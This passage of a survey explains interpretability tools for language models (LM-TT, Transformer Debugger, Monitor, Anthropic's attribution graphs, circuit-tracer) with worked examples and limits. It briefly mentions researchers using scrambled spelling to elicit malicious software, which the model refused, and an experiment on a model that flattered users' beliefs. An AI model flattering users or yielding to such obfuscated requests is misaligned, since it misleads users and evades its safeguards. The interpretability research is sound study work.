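The figure of 100 comes from Ferrando and Voita's work on the method. It compares only the computation needed to produce a graph, not the accuracy of the graph or how soon people understand a model with LM-TT. The comparison is also with the slow form of patching. Researchers have looked for shortcuts since the early days of patching, including methods that use gradients to estimate the effects of many patches from a few runs.

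Patching measures how the output would change if a component had behaved as it does on another text, whereas LM-TT measures how much each component contributed to a sum on the current text. A component can contribute a large share of that sum without affecting which word the model ranks highest.

### What each click opens

The graph serves as a menu for more detailed displays, most of which the tool computes only when the user asks for them:

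| The user clicks on | The tool displays |
|---|---|
| A triangle above a token | The graph for the prediction at that position |
| A circle (a residual stream state) | The tokens that the logit lens reads from the state, and those that the latest block promoted or suppressed |
| A green line (an attention link) | The head most responsible for the link, and the importance of the other heads |
| One head | Its attention map, its contribution map, and the tokens it promotes or suppresses |
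| A purple square (an MLP) | The neurons that contributed most at this step |
| One neuron | The tokens it promotes or suppresses |

Like AMICI's value-weighted attention, the contribution map takes into account how much a head copies from each token. Its values add up to the head's importance at that step, so an unimportant head has a faint map. LM-TT also ranks neurons by contribution, whereas several earlier tools ranked them by activation.

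In one of the paper's examples, OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, completes a sentence about a war that began in 1732. The MLP in layer 10 promotes numbers greater than 32, so the model predicts an end date later than the start. In another example, neurons in the layer 5 MLP suppress the token the model has just processed. The lists of suppressed tokens show some of the opposition that the importance score leaves out, but users have to click in the right place to see it.

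However, users can't switch off the layer 10 MLP in the interface to check whether the model would still choose a later year. They have to write code to do that, for example with TransformerLens, the library that LM-TT uses to record activations. For this kind of test, LM-TT offers less than Seq2Seq-Vis did in 2018.

Tufanov and colleagues suggest that the tool could help find components that amplify biases, or establish whether a model does arithmetic by computation or from memory. They don't investigate either question in the paper, or test the tool with users. They ran it on models with up to 30 billion parameters (learned weights), far larger than the models used with most of the tools described so far.

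The paper cites LM-Debugger, VISIT, Ecco, LIT, Inseq and Captum as earlier tools. LIT's creators included visualization researchers at Google, and LM-Debugger already let users intervene on a model's MLP layers. According to the paper, none of the six extracts the relevant part of the computation and indicates how important each component is. The paper does not discuss LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis, BertViz or Dodrio.

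### Transformer Debugger: why this word and not that one?

LM-TT explains a prediction without comparing it to an alternative, whereas OpenAI's Transformer Debugger (TDB), released in March 2024, has the user specify one. In *Transformer Debugger*, Mossing, Bills and colleagues say a typical question is why a model outputs "token A instead of token B" for a given prompt. They built TDB for small models while on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems more capable than people.

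Comparing two outputs removes much that is irrelevant. When Mary is the giver in Nanda's sentence, GPT-2 small has to predict that a name comes next and then choose the right one. Components that promote names in general help with the first task but don't explain why "John" scores higher than "Mary".

The arithmetic follows from how a model computes logits. If $h$ is the final vector after rescaling, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the unembedding columns of the two tokens, then

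$$\text{logit}(A) - \text{logit}(B) = h \cdot (u_A - u_B)$$

Apart from the rescaling, $h$ is the sum of the vectors the components wrote to the residual stream. A component that wrote $w$ therefore has a direct effect of $w \cdot (u_A - u_B)$ on the difference.

Suppose the column for "John" is $(2, 0)$ and the column for "Mary" is $(0, 2)$. A head that writes $(3, 3)$ raises both logits by 6, so its effect on the difference is 0. A head that writes $(1, 0.5)$ raises the "John" logit by 2 and the "Mary" logit by 1, so its effect is 1. The second head writes a much smaller vector but ranks higher, because it raises one logit more than the other.

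A component in an early layer may matter only because later components use its output, and the direct effect does not include this influence. TDB therefore also estimates a total effect by multiplying the component's activation by the gradient of the difference, the rate at which the difference changes with a small change in the activation. This needs few runs of the model, but it assumes that the effect of a small change can be scaled up to the effect of removing the component.

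TDB can apply these measures to attention heads, neurons, and SAE features for both attention and MLP layers. It shows an automated explanation beside each component, so the user doesn't have to open a separate dashboard to guess what a highly ranked neuron responds to. The user can then trace a component's activation back to the earlier components that caused it.

The other typical question that Mossing and colleagues give is why a particular head attends to a particular token. The question concerns the query-key (QK) half of the head, which LM-TT's graph does not explain.

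Without writing code, the user can then switch off a highly ranked component, rerun the model, and see how the output changes. This measures the component's effect, which the ranking only estimates. If turning off a head removes the preference for "John", the model relied on that head for this prompt.

A user who switches off one important head may still see only a small change and wrongly conclude that the head did little. OpenAI's *transformer-debugger* (2024), the tool's code repository, links to videos in which the developers investigate "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the end of such sentences. Researchers at Redwood Research, who had mapped this behaviour in GPT-2 small two years earlier, found that other heads partly take over when someone disables the name movers.

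### Monitor: groups of neurons in plain language

TDB ranks components individually, so its lists are hard to read when hundreds of neurons each contribute a little. In Transluce's Monitor, released in October 2024, the user chats with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and selects part of the conversation. Monitor then finds the neurons that matter there, groups those with similar descriptions, and displays each group under a common theme.

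Monitor requires a description of every neuron in advance. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons in the model (14,336 in each of 32 layers). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write the descriptions, because using the strongest commercial models for so many neurons would have been expensive. They report that its descriptions are about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics. The reliance on automated metrics limits this result, because OpenAI's explanations had also done well on one in the cases where Huang, Geiger and colleagues found them inaccurate.

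Once neurons have descriptions, a user can search for them with a phrase such as "Bible verses", without knowing their layers or numbers, and change a whole group at once. Suppressing the group sets its neurons' activations to zero while the model writes a new answer.

Transluce's best-known example concerns a mistake that many language models made in 2024. Asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, Llama chose 9.11. The groups that Monitor displayed included neurons described as responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to Bible verses. Both could explain the mistake, because 9/11 comes after 9/8 in the American date format, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When Transluce suppressed such neurons, the model gave the correct answer.

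This example shows well what the interface makes possible. Few people would have thought of the Bible as the cause of an arithmetic error, and the suppression test made the idea falsifiable. But the model was choosing between only two numbers, so one corrected answer is weak evidence. Accuracy over many pairs of numbers is a better measure, particularly if suppressing as many unrelated neurons doesn't change it.

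Even if suppressing these neurons greatly improved accuracy, that would be stronger evidence that they contribute to the mistake than that their label is correct. Suppose some of them respond to any numbering in which 11 comes after 8, including software versions and contract sections. If Bible verses activate them most strongly, verses will fill their top examples and the description will mention only the Bible. Suppressing the neurons would still correct the answer, even though the model had not treated 9.11 as a Bible verse.

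At least one person outside Transluce used Monitor on a different problem. In the comments on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' announcement of the lab, a reader describes asking Llama how many times the letter "r" occurs in "berry" and getting the answer zero. The reader had spent some time trying to debug such errors with SAEs, and reports succeeding with Monitor, by steps much like those for 9.8 and 9.11. The reader particularly liked the grouping of neurons. This is a single favourable anecdote, but the published accounts of the other two tools include no such report from a user with their own problem to solve.

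Someone in the same discussion also asked how Monitor could work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. All three tools need access to a model's activations, so an outside user can apply them only to open models.

### What the user has to know

The tools make different demands on a user's knowledge:

| | LM-TT | TDB | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user supplies | A text and a position in it | A prompt and two possible next tokens | A conversation |
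| The tool displays | A graph of states, heads and MLPs, with neurons on request | Ranked heads, neurons and SAE features | Groups of neurons |
| Main clue to a component's role | Tokens it promotes or suppresses | Automated explanation | Automated description |
| Test inside the tool | None | Switch off a component | Suppress a group |
| Background needed | Layers, attention heads, the residual stream | The same, and a sensible alternative output | Very little to begin |

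LM-TT requires the most knowledge to interpret because its graph follows the architecture closely. Someone who doesn't know what the residual stream is will struggle to understand the circles. TDB explains more in words, but its results depend on the second token the user chooses. Comparing "John" with "Mary" shows how the model chose between the names, while comparing "John" with "the" mostly shows why the model expected a name. TDB still produces a tidy ranking when the user chooses a bad second token.

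Monitor is the easiest of the three tools to start using and probably also the easiest to misuse. A newcomer can read a label like "Bible verses" without knowing what a neuron is, but needs to know about polysemantic neurons and top-activating examples to see why the label might be wrong. LM-TT's token lists are harder to read, but they don't depend on another model's summary.

All three tools also explain only how a model handles one text. By contrast, OpenAI's later paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which studies models with few connections, stresses that its circuits are "global rather than datapoint dependent", meaning that they describe how a model handles a task in general. Training such a model is very expensive, however, whereas LM-TT, TDB and Monitor work on existing models.

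### What became of them by 2026

LM-TT's built-in models, GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, are now old, although users can add others. Researchers still count its method, information-flow graphs, among the alternatives to patching that need less compute. *InTraVisTo* (2025), a tool for visualizing transformers, cites LM-TT alongside BertViz and Dodrio.

Development of TDB stopped less than three months after its release. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, and as of April 2025 the code had not changed since 4 June 2024. The repository had about 4,100 stars by April 2025, so development did not stop for lack of attention. Running TDB takes some effort because the user has to install it and start two programs, one to run the model and one to display the results.

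Neuronpedia has adopted the method OpenAI wrote to explain attention heads in TDB. The method, called *oai_attention-head*, produces labels such as "attends to the token 'iPhone' from the token 'Android'". OpenAI has also continued to explain outputs by comparing them with alternatives. In a later experiment described on its alignment blog, OpenAI took a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, and collected 148 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. It ranked SAE features by how much more they contributed to the bad answers than to the good ones, then steered the top 100 and found that many could improve the model's behaviour. Using whole answers and many prompts makes the comparison less dependent on one well-chosen pair of words.

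Transluce has published Monitor's code, but using it on another model requires a new set of neuron descriptions. Monitor's reliance on neurons looks less dated than it did in 2024, when many researchers were moving to SAE features, because later experiments showed that circuits of neurons can be as small and as faithful to the model as circuits of SAE features if researchers use the activations inside the MLP and a better attribution method. Still, most new tools for explaining a single output in 2025 used attribution graphs, which connect features instead of neurons and show how one leads to the next.

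## Attribution-graph explorers: Anthropic's interface and circuit-tracer

An attribution graph, like the graphs in LM-TT, traces one output of a model back to the words of the prompt. Most of its nodes are sparse features instead of whole attention heads and MLPs, so a user can try to read a path as a series of steps, such as a word activating a feature for some idea and that feature raising the probability of the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic computes these graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues also released a version of the interface Anthropic's researchers use to explore them.

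### Replacing the MLP layers

An MLP layer is nonlinear, so its output doesn't split neatly into a share for each input. Anthropic gets around this by swapping the MLPs for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature in a CLT reads the residual stream at one layer, and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

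- $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream vector at layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature activations there.
- JumpReLU keeps a score that exceeds a learned threshold and turns any other into zero.
- $W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ contains what the features of layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$.
- $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the estimate of the MLP's output at layer $\ell$.

The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. Models often strengthen the same idea in one layer after another, and an ordinary per-layer transcoder needs a new node each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in layer 1. But the original model may go through those steps, and the CLT graph doesn't show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, as the per-layer graph does.

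Anthropic trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When the largest CLT replaced all the research model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. That makes the replacement a poor basis for explaining any single prediction, even though the test was harder than ordinary text because it left out prompts that the model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

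Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement model for each prompt. They add the difference between each MLP's true output and the CLT's estimate as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values the original model computed. These adjustments guarantee that the model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

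### Computing the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, errors and candidate output tokens. A feature that is active on two tokens has two nodes. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much the target's input rises per unit of that activation. With attention and normalisation frozen, this relation is linear, so $w_{s\to t}$ is a fixed number for the prompt.

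For two features on the same token, ignoring attention, $w_{s\to t}$ is the dot product of the source's summed decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector. Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and decoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ for two successive layers, which sum to $(2, 1)$. If a later feature's encoder vector is $(0.5, -0.25)$, the dot product is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and the edge weight is $4 \times 0.75 = 3$. Between different tokens, the source's vector also passes through the OV circuits of attention heads and is scaled by the frozen attention weights. The program sums the contributions from all such routes using one backward pass through the model per target node.

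A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold, so the user can see how much each source contributed and which sources reduced the total. TDB's gradient estimates are not guaranteed to add up this way. The guarantee for attribution graphs holds only inside the replacement model. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there.

### Pruning a graph by hand

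Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues reduce them with a measure of influence that counts indirect routes to the output as well as direct ones:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, and divide it by the total for the same target, so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
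2. Add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total is
$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$
where $I$ is the identity matrix.
3. Take the rows of $B$ that belong to output tokens, and average them, weighted by the probability of each token. This gives every node an influence score.
4. Keep the highest-scoring nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total influence.
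5. Among the nodes that are left, score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges in the same way.

A graph with four nodes is small enough to do by hand. It has the input token "Dallas", one error node, one Texas feature and the output "Austin", with invented weights:

| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
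| "Dallas" → Texas | 8 | 0.8 |
| Error → Texas | 2 | 0.2 |
| Texas → "Austin" | 5 | 0.5 |
| "Dallas" → "Austin" | −3 | 0.3 |
| Error → "Austin" | 2 | 0.2 |

With the nodes in the order "Dallas", error, Texas, "Austin", the matrices are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0.8&0.2&0&0\\ 0.3&0.2&0.5&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0.4&0.1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

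The only paths with two edges run through Texas, with strengths of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ from "Dallas" and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ from the error. No path has more than two edges, so $A^3$ is zero. Adding the bottom rows gives an influence of $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$ for "Dallas", $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$ for the error and 0.5 for Texas.

These add up to 1.5. "Dallas" has 47% of the total and Texas 33%, which together make exactly 80%. A threshold of 0.8 therefore keeps both, along with the output, and removes the error node. The program then recalculates the shares without the error node. Texas now gets all its input from "Dallas", while "Austin" gets 5/8 from Texas and 3/8 from "Dallas". If "Austin" has a weight of 1, the edge scores are 0.625 for "Dallas" → Texas, 0.625 for Texas → "Austin" and 0.375 for "Dallas" → "Austin". The first two make up only 77% of the total, so an edge threshold of 0.98 keeps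 all three edges.

The example shows two things that a user of a pruned graph could miss. The direct edge from "Dallas" worked against "Austin" but still raised the influence score of "Dallas", because the score ignores signs. The error node supplied 30% of the influence in the full graph, but pruning removed it, so the pruned graph looks like a complete explanation. Ameisen and colleagues account for the second problem in their "completeness" score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from non-error nodes. For a pruned graph, they count every removed node as an error.

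The thresholds of 0.8 and 0.98 are the defaults in circuit-tracer, the open-source program for making these graphs, according to PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the page for a packaged copy of it. They match the values Anthropic uses, which Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs small enough to read. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, they report how the node threshold changes the graph:

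| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.95 to 0.8 removes three-quarters of the nodes for a fairly small loss of completeness. The loss gets steeper after that.

### The interface, pane by pane

A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues designed the interface for following paths through it, returning to nodes the user has already visited, and fetching the evidence about a feature only when the user needs it. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, divide the version in their library into four panes:

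| Pane | What it shows | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | All nodes left after pruning | Select a node; prune more or less |
| Connections | The nodes that most affect the selected node, and those it most affects | Move to the next node on a path |
| Feature | Top-activating examples, promoted and suppressed tokens, summary statistics | Write a label |
| Subgraph | Pinned nodes with their labels and weighted edges | Arrange nodes and group them into supernodes |

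In the graph pane, each column is a token of the prompt and each row is a layer, with the input at the bottom and the candidate outputs at the top. A node's position therefore shows where in the text and how deep in the model the feature was active. The hidden states in LSTMVis had no such order. With this layout, the user can see from an overview that, for instance, nearly all the activity is on two tokens. The user has to open a node to find out what it stands for.

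A typical session starts with the output token at the top of the graph. The user clicks on it, looks at its strongest inputs in the connections pane, and selects one to read its examples. If the feature seems to matter, the user pins it with Ctrl+click (Cmd+click on a Mac), labels it, and moves on to its inputs. Holding G while clicking on pinned nodes combines them into a supernode. By the end, the subgraph pane shows a small diagram of the pinned nodes.

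The web address stores this diagram. Hanna and colleagues link to a graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2 2B whose address lists 26 pinned nodes, 19 of them grouped into five supernodes. One entry, `20_15589_9`, is feature 15589 in layer 20 on token 9, "Dallas". The same feature has a separate node on token 10, "is". Anyone who opens the link sees the same selection and labels, and can dispute a particular grouping. OpenAI Microscope's permanent pages let people share single neurons in this way, while these links let them share a whole line of reasoning about a model.

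The interface takes practice. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call it "fairly complex" in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper that applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They redrew all their key results as simplified figures so that readers could follow the paper without the interface. As a result, most people who know about attribution graphs have seen them only after Anthropic's researchers chose and labelled the nodes.

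The feature pane has the weaknesses of any dashboard, and Anthropic found a good way to measure them. When Haiku adds two numbers below 100, there are only 10,000 possible pairs, so researchers can plot a feature's activation for all of them on a 100 × 100 grid. Diagonal lines mean that the feature depends on the sum, while a regular grid pattern means that it depends on the last digits. From these plots, Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made "numerous mistakes" when labelling the same features from text examples. For example, they had labelled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as "a sum ending in 5", because of what came next in the examples. Features for refusals or unknown people can't be plotted this way, and their labels are probably no better.

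### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph for the prompt, read the examples for its features, and gathered the features into supernodes. Some responded to the word "capital" and others to Texas. Still others promoted a particular kind of output, and these received labels such as "say a capital" and "say Austin". The diagram they drew has two main paths:

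- "Dallas" → Texas → say Austin → "Austin"
- "capital" → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"

The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. According to the graph, the model takes the two steps and uses this shortcut at the same time.

They tested the diagram on the original model by inhibiting one supernode at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on the Texas features. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

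The swap is more convincing. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found California features where the first graph had Texas features. They then ran the Dallas prompt again while inhibiting the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements worked too, although places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

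Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values, in layers 16 to 21. The chart of their results gives the probabilities for a slightly reworded prompt:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 30.3% |
| San | Not in the top five | 11.2% |

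An unrelated open model has a similar structure, which is reassuring, although two of Anthropic's original researchers also took part in this replication. The factors of −4 and 10 are large, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the answer depends on the Texas features at their normal strength.

Attribution graphs showed that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts writing the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to look for a rhyme when it reached the last word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku writes a second line ending in "rabbit". When they traced "rabbit" back, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line had begun. Steering those features at the line break changed the final word, but steering them at other tokens had no effect. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

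### How much an intervention proves

Interventions on a CLT are less independent of the graph than they seem. One feature writes to many layers, so adding its changed output at each one would count some effects twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. They compute the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed, so that only later layers react. They also keep the attention patterns frozen.

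Suppose the graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. Under constrained patching, inhibiting A is almost certain to weaken B, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues write that this result comes "for free", and that the real test is whether C and the word respond as the graph predicts. In the Dallas example, the weakening of the Texas features is therefore poor evidence on its own. The change in the model's answer is stronger evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues also regard effects on the output as the most important kind of validation.

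Researchers also have some freedom in how they run the experiments. Ameisen and colleagues usually try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect, and they choose the intervention strength by what works. To test the graphs without these choices, they switched off each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time and always over the same number of layers. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is high enough to make the graphs useful for deciding what to investigate, but too low to justify trusting any single edge.

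Another test compared how the original and replacement models respond to a disturbance. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew quickly over the following layers. A graph is therefore more reliable about neighbouring steps than about the long chains that make the most interesting explanations.

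### What the first graphs left out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The estimate is informal, but it comes from the people with the most practice, so it is normal for a newcomer to learn nothing from a first graph.

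Error nodes are one cause. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malicious software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The CLT had seen little text of this kind in training. This matters particularly for safety research, because people trying to get around a model's rules often write in unusual ways.

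The graphs also contain only active features, but an output can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay on unless the question contains a familiar name. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone, a user has to know why those features were off, but the graph has no nodes for them. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin. The interface can't suggest a comparison prompt, so the user has to think of one.

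The most serious gap is that the graphs treat attention patterns as frozen. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku says "Sally", which is a case of induction. The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. This shows that the model copied the word, but not why it attended to that word and no other, which is the main question. Nanda's induction stripe in CircuitsVis was more informative here, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that the case may count as a step backwards from earlier methods. A multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War exposed the same problem. The graph traced the model's answer, "B", to features on the letter B, but didn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was right.

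### Adding the missing half of attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where a head attends. A head's score for a pair of tokens, before the softmax, depends on the residual stream at both of them. If $x_q$ is the vector at the token that attends and $x_k$ the vector at the token it may attend to, each is roughly a sum of features, and the score becomes a sum over pairs:

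$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\,\big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j\big) + \dots$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature on the first token, $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature on the second, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's QK circuit. The dots stand for terms with biases and reconstruction errors. Suppose a "first name" feature has an activation of 2 on "Sally", and a "title before a name" feature has an activation of 3 on "Aunt". If $W_{QK}$ gives this pair a value of 0.5, the pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions.

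A model has many heads, so the user also needs to know which of them carried a given edge. For an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, the contribution of head $h$, its "head loading", is

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^\top O_h V_h\,v_s\big)\,\alpha_h$$

where $O_h V_h$ is the head's OV circuit and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight between the two tokens. This works only if the edge passes through a single attention layer. Between transcoder features several layers apart, there are far too many possible chains of heads to list. Kamath and colleagues therefore build these graphs from SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer. In exchange, they give up the linear edges through the MLPs that transcoders had made possible.

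In the interface, the user starts from an edge between two tokens, finds the heads with the highest loadings, and opens a list of one head's feature pairs, sorted by size. Pointing at a feature shows its examples. The list shows named features where BertViz had shown only unnamed entries of query and key vectors.

With it, Kamath and colleagues could explain both failures. In the Aunt Sally prompt, one set of heads moves information from the first "Aunt" to the "Sally" after it, which gives "Sally" a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from these heads' input, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted typical aunts' names instead. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this effect, probably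 because other heads take over when a few stop attending.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads respond to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Reducing these features there and adding them to another option changed the model's choice. Error nodes hide much of the previous step, in which the model recognises 1945 as correct.

In a third case, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Surprisingly, the model doesn't seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare. The features on "banana" at the start of the edge looked much the same in both versions of the prompt, but different heads carried the information. The original graphs didn't record heads, so the edges would have looked almost alike.

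QK attributions explain the score for one pair of tokens. The softmax then normalizes scores across tokens, so a head may attend to one word because something suppressed its attention to another. The interface has the data to show this, but users have to look for it by hand. Induction should also depend on how recently each name appeared, but Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for later work.

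They also considered giving attention its own nodes, through a transcoder for attention layers or SAEs on their outputs, but decided against both because errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. The research group OpenMOSS took up the idea in 2026 with graphs that include attention nodes. An attention node can appear in the graph pane next to the features, where the user can pin it and follow its inputs, whereas a QK attribution is hidden until the user asks about a particular edge.

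### circuit-tracer and the Neuronpedia version

Nobody outside Anthropic could run the original method on Claude. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released an open-source version for models that anyone can download. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in its fellowship programme, wrote the circuit-tracer library, and the organisation behind Neuronpedia added the graphs to its site. According to Hanna and colleagues, researchers previously had to combine several libraries to find, display and test such a graph, and the largest model in earlier open-source work had 2 billion parameters. By November 2025, circuit-tracer worked on models with up to 14 billion.

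In Python, the user loads a model with its transcoders and passes in a prompt. The library traces back from the most likely next tokens, using as many as it needs to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. It can also start from the difference between two tokens' logits, as TDB did. Further commands prune the graph and open the interface in a browser. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library leaves most of their weights on disk until it needs them, which lets a small model fit on Google Colab's free GPUs.

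Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,844 hours. Most of the models in circuit-tracer therefore have only per-layer transcoders, which produce longer paths. The later package page on PyPI lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these need a slower, experimental mode.

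Visitors to Neuronpedia see none of this. They type a prompt, and a graph appears a few seconds later. Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June, two weeks after the release. Researchers who compute graphs in another way can upload them in the site's format and use the same panes. Early examples came from the non-profit EleutherAI and from the company Goodfire, whose graphs were for GPT-2 small.

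The graphs exposed a weakness in Neuronpedia's automated explanations. A graph shows dozens of labels at once, so they have to be short, and many important features near the output matter because of the word they promote rather than the text they respond to. The older method mostly considered the tokens on which a feature was active. Lin and his team wrote a new one that also gives the model writing the explanations the tokens that come next and the tokens the feature promotes. For a feature that is always followed by the digit 8, the old method produced "citation numbers" and the new one "say 8". For feature 5943 in layer 21 of Gemma-2 2B, the old explanation mixed places, politics and code, while the new one is "cities". A feature with the same layer and number is in the "capital cities" supernode of the Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues link to, so the new label fits a person's reading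 of the graph. Lin gives only examples chosen to illustrate the improvement, and no overall measure of accuracy.

At first, users had to copy a graph's feature numbers into Python to test it. In August 2025, Neuronpedia added steering from the graph itself, which users do by pinning at least one node and clicking "Steer" in the subgraph pane. They can now trace an output and test the explanation in one display, as in Seq2Seq-Vis, at least for some small models.

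Results from circuit-tracer are not always directly comparable with Anthropic's. The library offers constrained patching but by default uses iterative patching, which recalculates the features within the chosen layers after each change. This captures more of each change's effects but can let errors build up, and Ameisen and colleagues consider it the less precise way to check an edge. Testing the same graph with both methods could give different results.

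Hanna and colleagues evaluate the library by repeating two of Anthropic's case studies. One uses the Dallas prompt. In the other, Gemma is continuing a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan and switches to English when they turn down the Spanish features. These cases show that the software works and that the findings extend to another model, but not whether someone who didn't already know the answer would find it with the interface.

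### A simpler interface to build on

Anthropic released a reduced version of its own frontend. Anthropic's researchers use a grid of panels they can rearrange, which made it easier to try new displays and fit thousands of features on a screen. Ameisen and colleagues removed several analysis tools from the public version and suggested that others might want to rebuild them. Uploading graphs to Neuronpedia doesn't remove these limits, because uploaded graphs appear in the same fixed panes as everyone else's.

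CLT-Forge, a library for cross-layer transcoders released in March 2026, has its own interface for this reason. Its developers wanted something simpler that they could extend themselves. For a team that trains its own transcoders and keeps changing how it computes the graphs, a plain interface whose code it understands can be more useful than a polished one. But graphs and annotations are harder to share when each group displays them differently.

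## Grouping graph nodes by hand and by machine

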